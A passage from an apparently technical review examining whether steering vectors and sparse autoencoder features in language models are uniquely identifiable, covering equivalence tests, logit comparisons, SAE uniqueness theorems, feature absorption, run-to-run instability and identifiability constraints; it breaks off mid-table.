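The first version of the paper, titled *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reported that orthogonal perturbations kept 95% to 100% of the steering effect. The team also steered with the random vectors alone. For Qwen, their effect came within 1% of the steering vector's on every trait. For Llama, it reached 96% to 97% of the steering vector's on formality and humour. The first version also listed four assumptions that might restore identifiability.

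The published percentages could be ratios of scores or ratios of improvements over the unsteered model. Suppose the unsteered model scores 0.60 for formality, the steering vector v raises the score to 0.62, and a random vector raises it to 0.61. The ratio of the scores is 98%, but the ratio of the improvements is 50%. If the published percentages are ratios of scores, they could be close to 100% simply because neither vector did much. If they are ratios of improvements, a random vector made the text about as formal as v did, even though v was computed from examples of formal text. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that v had an effect specific to formality. Two vectors that both fail to steer are equivalent on this measure, so equivalence doesn't tell us how many directions encode the trait.

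### No detected difference is not equivalence

Even with a working steering vector, a small observed d would not be enough to show that the effects are the same, because a small experiment often fails to detect a difference that exists. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would be harmless, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The usual form of the test uses a 90% interval, which limits the chance of falsely claiming equivalence to 5%.

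Qwen's average d is 0.08, and the margin is 0.2. If the 1,000 replies per vector were independent, the standard error of d would be about √(2/1,000) = 0.045, and Qwen would pass because the interval, 0.01 to 0.15, falls within the margin. But ten replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If they carried no more information than a single reply, the standard error would be √(2/100) = 0.14, and the interval would run from −0.15 to 0.31, too wide to claim equivalence. The true standard error lies between these two values, and an analysis that compared v with v′ prompt by prompt could narrow the interval.

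A second experiment is evidence against equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on standard prompts, new topics, new genres such as emails and tweets, and safety-related prompts. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.35, so every value exceeded their threshold of 0.2. On standard prompts, Llama's values for formality, politeness and humour were 0.30, 0.37 and 0.29, compared with 0.10, 0.09 and 0.12 in the main test.

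Venkatesh and Kurapath describe most of these differences as small and conclude that the vectors remain largely equivalent. The qualifier "largely" weakens this conclusion considerably, because two vectors that give different outputs in any setting are by definition not observationally equivalent, however small the difference.

### The logit comparison

The formality score ignores most of what a model does, so the team also compared next-token logits directly. Here the added vector v⊥ had the same length as v. They measured how far it moved the logits, and divided this by the distance between the logits under v and under a separate random vector r, again of the same length:

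R = ‖F(h + v) − F(h + v + v⊥)‖ / ‖F(h + v) − F(h + r)‖.

R would be below 1 even in a model with no null space, though Venkatesh and Kurapath take the fact that it was below 1 in every case as evidence for large equivalence classes. The edits compared in the numerator, v and v + v⊥, are a distance |v| apart. Those in the denominator, v and r, are almost at right angles, so they are about √2|v| apart. If the later layers only copied the activation to the output, R would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71.

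Real models are more sensitive to some directions than others. Let a be the size of the logit change that v causes, and b the size of the change from a random vector of equal length. Treating the response as linear and the two changes as roughly orthogonal,

R ≈ b / √(a² + b²).

This is below 1 whenever steering has any effect. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of a/b for each reported R:

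| Model and trait | Reported R | Effect of v relative to a random vector (a/b) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, humour | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, formality | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Llama, humour | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| Llama, formality | 0.49 | 1.8 |

The last column is calculated from the published ratios rather than measured, but it is far from showing near-perfect equivalence. In Qwen, a random vector moves the logits at least as far as the steering vector does. Qwen's ratios for formality and politeness are close to what a model that copied its activation would produce. The lowest R in the table is 0.49, whereas an addition from the null space would hardly have moved the logits and would have given an R near zero.

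Some of this movement may have no effect on the output probabilities, since a constant added to every logit cancels in the softmax. The model's top choice of next token was the same under v and v + v⊥ in 81% to 96% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the steered and unsteered models agree, because many next tokens are easy to predict and steering with v may itself leave most of them unchanged.

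### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

Other experiments give better evidence that very different vectors can have similar effects. In 2024, a researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher then used an optimiser to search for a second vector, orthogonal to the first, that reproduced its effect on the activations at layer 16, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. Activations in this model have 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 nonzero vectors can be orthogonal to one another. More than 800 of the vectors found this way made the model write code. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities on the test prompt also stayed very close to those under the original vector.

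The 800 vectors could all act on a single representation of code rather than 800 separate ones. Suppose one direction w controls the behaviour, and any vector with a large enough component along w triggers it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both have a component of 0.71 along w = (0.71, 0.71). The squared cosines between w and a set of orthogonal vectors can add up to at most 1, so 800 orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.035 with w. A vector with such a small cosine must be long to work, and the new vectors were around 20 long, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model stopped writing code.

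If all the vectors share a component along w, combining them should strengthen it. The average of the first 20 vectors didn't produce code, but averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a vector that is shorter by a factor of √n, which here reduces the length from 20 to about 4.5. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, the model wrote code again. For another set of vectors, which made the model produce science and mathematics problems, the rescaled averages worked only some of the time. One shared direction is therefore a plausible explanation for code, but perhaps not for every behaviour.

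*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a continuous region of effective directions. The region is a cone, meaning all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

of k orthogonal vectors. Every direction in the cone is supposed to control whether the model refuses a request, and the researchers checked this by sampling 256 vectors from each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The vectors b₁ and b₂ have a cosine of zero, and the direction midway between all five has a cosine of 0.45 with each. Choosing one of these and calling it "the refusal direction" would be arbitrary unless there were some further reason to prefer it.

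However, two directions can control the same behaviour without being observationally equivalent. Both can control refusal, for example, but differ in how they affect tone, accuracy or word choice. A five-dimensional cone is also a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so these results don't suggest that almost any direction controls refusal.

### How much the outputs can determine

How much of Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument holds depends on what the experimenter measures. If the only measurement is a single score, the argument holds even without a null space. In the linear case, a score that depends only on the component along w is the same for every vector v′ with w·v′ = w·v. In 4,096 dimensions, these vectors form a 4,095-dimensional space. A successful change in formality therefore isn't enough to identify the vector that caused it, let alone to show that the model represents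 formality along that vector.

Full logits on many prompts are far more informative. How precisely they determine v depends on the smallest difference the experimenter can detect. Call this δ. To first order, v′ goes undetected on a prompt if

α‖J(x)(v′ − v)‖ < δ.

Along a direction with singular value σ, the two vectors can therefore differ by up to δ/(ασ). With δ = 1 and α = 1, the possible difference is 0.01 for a singular value of 100, 1 for a singular value of 1, and 10 for a singular value of 0.1. For a steering vector of length 5, a difference of 1 at right angles changes its direction by 11 degrees, and a difference of 10 changes it by 63 degrees. If the error is random, taking four times as many samples halves δ and therefore the possible difference. Doubling the strength α also halves the possible difference, as long as the linear approximation holds. The experimenter can reduce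 the ambiguity along every direction except an exact null direction that all prompts share.

Existing experiments haven't established how large this ambiguity is in Llama or Qwen. A direct test would sum J(x)ᵀJ(x) over many prompts, find the directions to which the model is least sensitive, and add those to a steering vector instead of random ones. The added vectors would need to be as long as the steering vector, and the test would need to cover new prompts and several steering strengths. Venkatesh and Kurapath list measuring the size of the null space as future work.

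## Whether sparse dictionaries recover unique features

Experiments on outputs test one steering vector at a time, and they can't rule out that another vector would work equally well. Sparse dictionary methods instead search for a single list of directions that can rebuild every activation at a layer, using only a few directions for each token. If only one list could do this, its entries would be good candidates for the directions the model uses to represent concepts, and researchers could steer with them without collecting pairs of prompts.

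### How a sparse autoencoder works

The search relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This is possible if only a few concepts apply to any one token. In symbols,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where d₁ to dₘ are the dictionary entries, each of length one, and m is much larger than n, the number of dimensions. The list of weights z is a sparse code, meaning that most of its values are zero.

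A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and a fast way to compute the codes at the same time. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version, the TopK SAE. It processes each activation in three steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned constant b from h, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds another constant. This gives one score for each dictionary entry.
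2. The TopK function keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result is the code z.
3. The decoder, a matrix D whose columns are the dictionary entries, computes the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average ‖h − ĥ‖². Other versions enforce sparsity differently. The standard SAE sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|) to the loss. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry, and BatchTopK SAEs limit the total number of active entries across a batch of activations rather than the number in each activation.

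To steer with feature j, a researcher adds a multiple of its decoder column dⱼ to the activation: h → h + αdⱼ. This edit uses only the dictionary, but researchers often choose the feature by reading the texts on which it is active, and which texts those are depends on the codes too. The two questions about uniqueness are therefore whether an activation has only one sparse code once the dictionary is fixed, and whether only one dictionary fits the activations.

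### Whether the code is unique

Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 5 times the third entry, but also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Only the first decomposition is valid if one entry may be active, but both are valid if up to two may be, and then the activation doesn't determine which concepts are present.

In general, suppose two codes z and z′ with at most k active entries each give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero values. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k dictionary entries is linearly independent. Nobody can check every set in a large dictionary, so mathematicians use a simpler measure, the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest cosine in size between any two entries. Suppose s entries are dependent, so that c₁d₁ + … + cₛdₛ = 0, and let c₁ be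 the largest coefficient in size. Taking the dot product with d₁ gives

|c₁| = |c₂(d₂·d₁) + … + cₛ(dₛ·d₁)| ≤ (s − 1)μ|c₁|,

so s must be at least 1 + 1/μ, a bound that *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) also gives. If 2k is smaller than this, no set of 2k entries can be dependent. The code is therefore unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits this theorem to papers by Donoho and co-authors, including one with Elad in 2003.

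This condition is very hard to meet for language models. By the Welch bound, the coherence of m unit vectors in n dimensions is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the bound is about 0.019 for a dictionary of 16,384 entries. The condition therefore guarantees a unique code only up to 26 active entries, even for an ideal dictionary of this size. With 73,728 entries, the limit falls to 24. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of that larger size on this model, with 80 to 320 active entries.

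Actual dictionaries are further from the ideal. Among 16,384 random directions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.12, which reduces the limit to 4 active entries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite entries, because most SAEs don't allow negative weights. Even one such pair limits the guarantee to a single active entry, because its cosine is close to 1 in absolute value.

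A code can still be unique when the guarantee doesn't apply. In a randomly oriented dictionary, any 2,304 entries are linearly independent, so exact codes are unique up to 1,152 active entries, far more than Korznikov and colleagues used. But SAE codes are only approximate. With 160 active entries, the JumpReLU SAE in their study explained 85% of the variance in the activations. Several codes may reach that accuracy even if only one could be exact.

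How much such codes can differ depends on how close sets of entries are to being dependent. Suppose that, for every z with up to 2k nonzero values,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

a condition called the restricted isometry property. If two codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). For an activation of length one, explaining 85% of the variance corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.39. With δ = 0.5, the bound is then 1.1, which allows the two codes to be completely different.

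Nelson and colleagues use a weaker condition, which can be measured because it covers only combinations of entries that occur in the data. If two SAEs satisfy it and reconstruct the data well, and the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the SAEs' dictionaries and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. They also prove that there is a dictionary for which two equally accurate encoders can activate different entries. Two training runs could therefore produce the same dictionary but encoders that detect different concepts in the same text, though the proof doesn't show that SAEs learn such dictionaries.

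### Whether the dictionary is unique

Sparsity can rule out the linear mixtures that make reconstruction alone unreliable. In the earlier example, formality and length had the steering vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the method returned (5, 1) and (3, 1). A text with formality 1 and length 0 has the activation (2, 0), which takes one active entry in the true dictionary but two in the mixed dictionary, since (2, 0) = (5, 1) − (3, 1). If every text had only one of the two concepts, a limit of one active entry would exclude the mixture.

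*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) generalises this argument. With one active entry per activation (k = 1), all activations lie on m lines through the origin, and any dictionary that reproduces them with one active entry must have an entry on each line. With larger k, each combination of k entries spans a subspace, and the individual entries are the directions that overlapping subspaces share. Hillar and Sommer prove that if different k-sparse codes always give different activations, then enough samples determine the dictionary up to permutation and scaling. Drawing k + 1 random samples for each combination of k entries is enough.

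In a small problem, it is easy to generate enough samples to cover every combination of active entries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated 50,000 samples from 16 entries in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. There are 560 combinations, so 2,240 well-spread samples would be enough. The entries of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But for 16,384 entries with 64 active, the same formula gives more than 10¹⁸⁰ samples, while Lim and colleagues trained on up to a billion tokens. No training text could contain every combination of 64 concepts, though fewer samples may be enough in practice.

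Hillar and Sommer assume that the researcher knows the size of the dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version of the result that identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data when the number of features is unknown. Joshi and colleagues get their guarantee by training on differences between texts.

Theorems about the SAE's own loss are less encouraging. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs whose decoder is the transpose of the encoder. It proves that the best solution is unique and recovers every concept in the limit where concepts are so rare that at most one is active at a time. Outside this limit, recovery can fail. In one example, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2),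 and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. A better encoder could not fix this, because both sets of strengths give the same activation.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE with more entries than there are concepts can have zero loss without recovering any of them. For example, suppose the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) appear one at a time, and an SAE learns the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It can reconstruct (1, 0) as half of the first plus half of the second, and (0, 1) as half of the first plus half of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but every learned direction is at least 45 degrees from both concepts.

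Setting k, the maximum number of active entries, to one would rule out this dictionary, but setting it to two would not, so the wrong k can produce the wrong features. Reconstruction error doesn't show whether k is wrong because, as Song and colleagues note, it keeps falling as k rises. They found that if k is too large, the SAE can represent the same activation in several ways, and if k is too small, it represents concepts inconsistently. Both errors reduced recovery of the true entries in their synthetic data.

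Even with a suitable k, training may stop at a poor solution. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE in which one entry responds to two concepts and reconstructs each as their average, while the other entry is never active. The encoder and decoder gradients are both zero in this state, so further training does not change it.

### Feature absorption

When one concept implies another, the sparsest dictionary may not separate them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L and a feature for the word "lion". If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation for "lion" is (1, 1) and needs two active entries. An SAE can use just one by learning an entry along (1, 1) in place of (0, 1). For a standard SAE, this reduces the sparsity penalty on "lion" from 2λ to 1.41λ with no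 loss of accuracy. The feature for the letter L is then inactive on "lion" but active on other words that start with L, which researchers call feature absorption.

Steering with the "lion" column would now also promote words that start with L, and ablating the L column would not remove the letter from "lion". More text can't help, because the word never appears without its first letter. Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes this case by assuming that, for every entry, some two inputs share that entry and no other. The assumption fails for "lion", because any two inputs with that concept also share starting with L. Many other concepts imply a second one in the same way, as "poodle" implies "dog" and "French" implies "language".

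### Differences between training runs

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialisation, so the data and the training method don't determine a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 entries on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

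Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its description predicted when it was active with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have missed the legal feature.

A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard for steering. It allows matched columns to be about 46 degrees apart, so that each has a component of 0.7 along the other and 0.71 orthogonal to it. Two runs could therefore share a feature by this definition and still give steering vectors with different side effects.

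Song and colleagues reply that better choices can make SAEs much more consistent. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M, features matched between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. They chose the training settings that gave the best agreement, and this average is not directly comparable with the 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold. The average was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. They acknowledge that some rare features may be critical.

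Newer experiments support the view that training choices matter. Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The activations have 512 dimensions, so exact codes can be unique only up to k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were rarely active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

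Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. Removing them barely affected the model's next-token predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Researchers who steer with a frequent, stable feature therefore have less reason to worry about non-uniqueness than the 75% average suggests.

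Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces, and suggest that each run chooses different axes within the same region. If so, the features would be identifiable within that region only up to a linear transformation, which is not enough for steering single concepts. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60% of the full space's dimension, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

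### The encoder gap

An SAE can also learn a good dictionary but compute poor codes from it. The encoder computes its scores with one matrix multiplication, so other active concepts affect each entry's score. Suppose the dictionary has the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the activation is (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two. If the encoder uses the entries themselves as its weights, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.2. With k = 2, TopK keeps the third entry and one of the others, and no combination of those gives (1, 1, 0). Searching all pairs would find the exact code.

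Training can correct a case like this by changing the encoder's weights, but it can't remove all such interference. That would require the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix to equal the m × m identity, but this product has rank at most n, which is smaller than m.

Nelson and colleagues measured this gap by recomputing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that adds one entry at a time and refits all the weights after each addition. They then measured the overlap between codes from different training runs as the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The SAEs had 4,096 entries and allowed negative weights.

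| Data and type of encoder | Overlap using the encoder | Overlap using matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ordinary encoder | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M, ordinary encoder | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, five-step encoder | 0.38 | 0.34 |

In the synthetic data, the ordinary encoder was clearly the problem, because the runs had learned nearly the same dictionary (average cosine 0.94) and matching pursuit recovered nearly the same codes. An encoder that refines its codes in five steps, trained with a penalty that favours well-separated entries, solved the problem. On Pythia-160M, however, the ordinary encoder gave more consistent codes than matching pursuit, and the five-step encoder made the codes less consistent even though it reconstructed the activations better. Matching pursuit is an imperfect reference, since it would also choose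 the wrong entry first in the three-entry example, but these results suggest that a better encoder alone won't make SAE codes unique on real activations.

Similar dictionaries don't guarantee similar codes. Ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81 between matched entries, but the sets of entries active on a token had an overlap of only 0.40, meaning that about 23 of the 40 entries active in one run were also active in the other. A researcher who looks for a steering feature by reading the texts that activate it could therefore reach different conclusions from two SAEs with similar dictionaries.

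### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Researchers usually can't check an SAE against the true concepts, so they judge it by reconstruction, interpretability and performance on other tasks. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores on these measures mean the SAE has found the right features. They first generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

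The coherence condition guarantees unique codes for at most 5 active entries in this setting, so the TopK result shows that recovery can succeed far outside the guarantee. It also shows that the data contained enough information for recovery, and that the BatchTopK SAE failed because of how it learned. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell which had recovered more.

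The next experiment used SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with some parts kept at or near random values. In one version, each decoder column started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a causal editing test. That test checks whether changing the features for "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there.

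Even with this restriction, these SAEs could learn a good deal about real concepts. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point, which is far higher than is typical for two random directions.

Completely fixed random columns are a cleaner test, and they did worse on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. On causal editing, the BatchTopK version scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for its trained counterpart. But fixed random columns could match a trained SAE at finding a single feature that predicts a concept such as sentiment, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

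Training improves SAEs, but a model may not use a feature even if it is interpretable and predicts a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar result by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible descriptions of the features.

### Choosing a feature to steer with

One response to these problems is to keep only features that reappear across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Lim and colleagues found a way to identify stable features with less computation, using six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature was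 to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the team. In theory, crowding makes codes harder to determine, but here it seems to mark regions that every run represents in detail.

However, features can be stable across training runs and still be incorrect. Principal component analysis finds the same directions every time, provided their variances differ, but those directions usually mix several concepts. SAEs could likewise learn the same absorbed feature in every run, such as "lion plus the letter L". A difference between two runs does show that at least one of them has missed or distorted something.

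A feature can change behaviour without being unique or correct. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) compares two scores for choosing one. Both start by multiplying the feature's column by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens the feature should promote. The input score measures whether the feature is active on those tokens, and the output score measures whether adding the feature makes the model generate them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The tests covered single features in the Gemma 2 models.

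Reading the texts that activate a feature is a poor way to choose a steering vector, because a feature, like a probe, can detect a concept in the input without having much effect on what the model writes.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering. Features whose directions were close to that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well. This could be because SAEs often split one concept among several similar features, any of which may be enough to change the model's behaviour.

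## Constraints that can single out one direction

An ordinary sparse autoencoder assumes that few concepts are present at a time, and different training runs can find different features that satisfy this assumption. Stronger assumptions might leave only one solution. In the first version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath proposed four conditions, each meant to identify steering vectors up to order and scale: statistically independent concepts, a sparse steering vector, data from several environments, and consistency between layers. They dropped the proposal in a later version, where they say their experiments do not test whether independence, sparsity or invariance constraints would work.

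### Independent concepts

The first condition, that the concepts are independent, would let researchers apply independent component analysis (ICA) to activations of the form h = Az + noise, where z lists the concept values and the columns of A are the steering vectors. The ICA theorem also requires that at most one concept is Gaussian and that the columns of A are linearly independent.

Suppose two independent concepts s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 also have variance one and are uncorrelated, so their covariances are the same as those of the originals. But whenever one mixture is nonzero, the other is zero, so the mixtures fail ICA's independence requirement. The same mixtures of two Gaussian concepts would be independent, which is why the theorem allows only one Gaussian concept.

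In real text, formality and politeness tend to occur together. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that independence is an idealisation, and a little algebra shows what depends on it. If f is formality, p is politeness and α is any number, then

v₁f + v₂p = v₁(f + αp) + (v₂ − αv₁)p.

Taking f + αp as the first concept gives a different steering vector for politeness, and without independence the activations are equally consistent with both descriptions. A researcher could balance the data, with as many polite casual texts as polite formal ones. But this requires labels for both concepts, and with those labels, a difference of means on the balanced data would give the two vectors without ICA.

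The theorem also requires that there be no more concepts than activation dimensions, but under the superposition hypothesis models have more. ICA uses only activations and can return a direction that has no effect on later layers, so it could support a claim about representation but not about computation.

### A sparse steering vector

The second condition comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The signal is the steering vector v, and the measurement is its first-order effect on the logits, y = Jv + noise. If v has at most s nonzero entries, and J satisfies the restricted isometry property for 2s entries with a constant below √2 − 1 (about 0.414), then no other vector with at most s nonzero entries has the same effect. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries recovers v.

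This would require the Jacobian to be very even across coordinates. For edits to a single coordinate, the property requires squared effects to lie between 0.586 and 1.414, so the most influential coordinate can have at most 1.55 times the effect of the least influential one. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that Jacobians typically don't satisfy the property automatically, and that researchers would need to check it or choose prompts that ensure it holds.

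A more fundamental problem is that sparsity depends on the basis. The vector (1, 0) has one nonzero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect the vector for formality to have only a few nonzero entries. It might be sparse in a learned dictionary, but then it is only as well determined as the dictionary.

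### Several environments

The third condition relies on accidental correlations changing from one setting to another. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's example, formality occurs with jargon in academic writing, a professional tone in business writing and precise language in legal writing. A vector from any one setting would also include the trait that accompanies formality there, but what all three vectors share should be formality.

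They borrow invariant risk minimisation, which looks for an encoder Φ such that a single predictor based on Φ(h) is optimal in every environment. They assume that the concepts affect the output in the same way everywhere, that no hidden factor influences both the environment and the outcome, and that there are at least k + 1 environments for k concepts. Even under these assumptions, as they acknowledge, the theorem they cite recovers the concepts only up to an unknown invertible transformation. That transformation can mix concepts such as formality and politeness, so the theorem gives a weaker result than their proposition, which claims recovery up to permutation and scaling.

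They then use the gradient of each encoder output as a steering vector, which confuses a vector that measures a concept with one that changes it. In the earlier example, formality and length had the steering vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the formality of an activation (x, y) is (x − y)/2. Adding the gradient of this function, (0.5, −0.5), raises formality by 0.5 but also lowers length by 0.5.

Invariance also can't separate a concept from a feature that accompanies it in every setting. If formal texts are longer in all three settings, length will look like part of formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared environments in their experiments to see whether different vectors kept similar effects, but did not try to extract the shared direction.

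### Consistency across layers

The last condition is that a genuine steering vector should carry over from one layer to the next, so that vᵢ₊₁ ≈ Wᵢvᵢ, where the matrix Wᵢ describes layer i's effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a direction with no effect on the output at one layer generally has an effect once it reaches the next, so checking several layers reveals it.

The chain rule contradicts this. For an edit at the last token, the Jacobians satisfy Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁Wᵢ, provided that Wᵢ is the layer's actual Jacobian. If Jᵢn = 0, then Jᵢ₊₁(Wᵢn) = 0 too, so an edit that doesn't affect the output can't start to affect it at a later layer. If Wᵢ is some other matrix, such as one of the layer's weight matrices, the null direction may appear to have an effect, but only because Wᵢn is not the change that the edit produces at the next layer.

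The check could still be useful if a researcher estimated a vector separately at each layer and compared the results, since noise would differ between layers. But it would not detect a confound. If the vector for formality at layer 8 includes length, and the model carries both forward, the vector at layer 12 will include length too. Venkatesh and Kurapath say only that consistency narrows the options without guaranteeing a unique answer.

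### Sparse shifts between texts

According to *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), researchers impose sparsity on ordinary SAEs in the hope that each feature will match one concept. Joshi and colleagues prove such a match for their sparse shift autoencoder, under assumptions about how texts differ from each other. Their method is the most direct attempt so far to make steering vectors identifiable.

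The method starts from pairs of texts. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three of the five concepts in the phrase change (the descriptive adjective, the colour and the texture), but the pair has no labels identifying them. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and trains a linear encoder and decoder to reconstruct the difference from a short code. A constraint limits the average number of nonzero entries in the code to a chosen value β. The columns of the decoder are the candidate steering vectors.

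The proof uses four assumptions:

- **Linearity.** Activations are a linear function of the concepts, so a concept shift Δc changes the activation by AΔc.
- **Independent directions.** The steering vectors of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent. There can be no more of them than activation dimensions.
- **Spanning shifts.** The observed shifts cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
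- **Diverse shifts.** For any concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in every other concept. The amounts of change also vary continuously.

The first three give the linear grade. Let R be the encoder matrix and Q the decoder matrix, ignoring the constant terms. Perfect reconstruction means QRAΔc = AΔc for every shift. Since the shifts span the space, QRA = A. The columns of A are independent, so the square matrix RA must be invertible. Then Q = AL, where L is the inverse of RA, so each learned vector may still be a mixture of the true ones.

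Sparsity then removes the mixing. The learned code for a shift is L⁻¹Δc, and β is set to the true average number of concepts that change. Suppose there are three concepts, and each pair of texts changes 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 1 and 3, equally often. This passes the diversity condition. For example, when concept 1 stays fixed, concepts 2 and 3 both change. Now compare the true code (c₁, c₂, c₃) with the mixed code (c₁ + c₂, c₂, c₃), where each c is the amount by which that concept changes:

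| Concepts that change | Nonzero entries in the true code | Nonzero entries in the mixed code |
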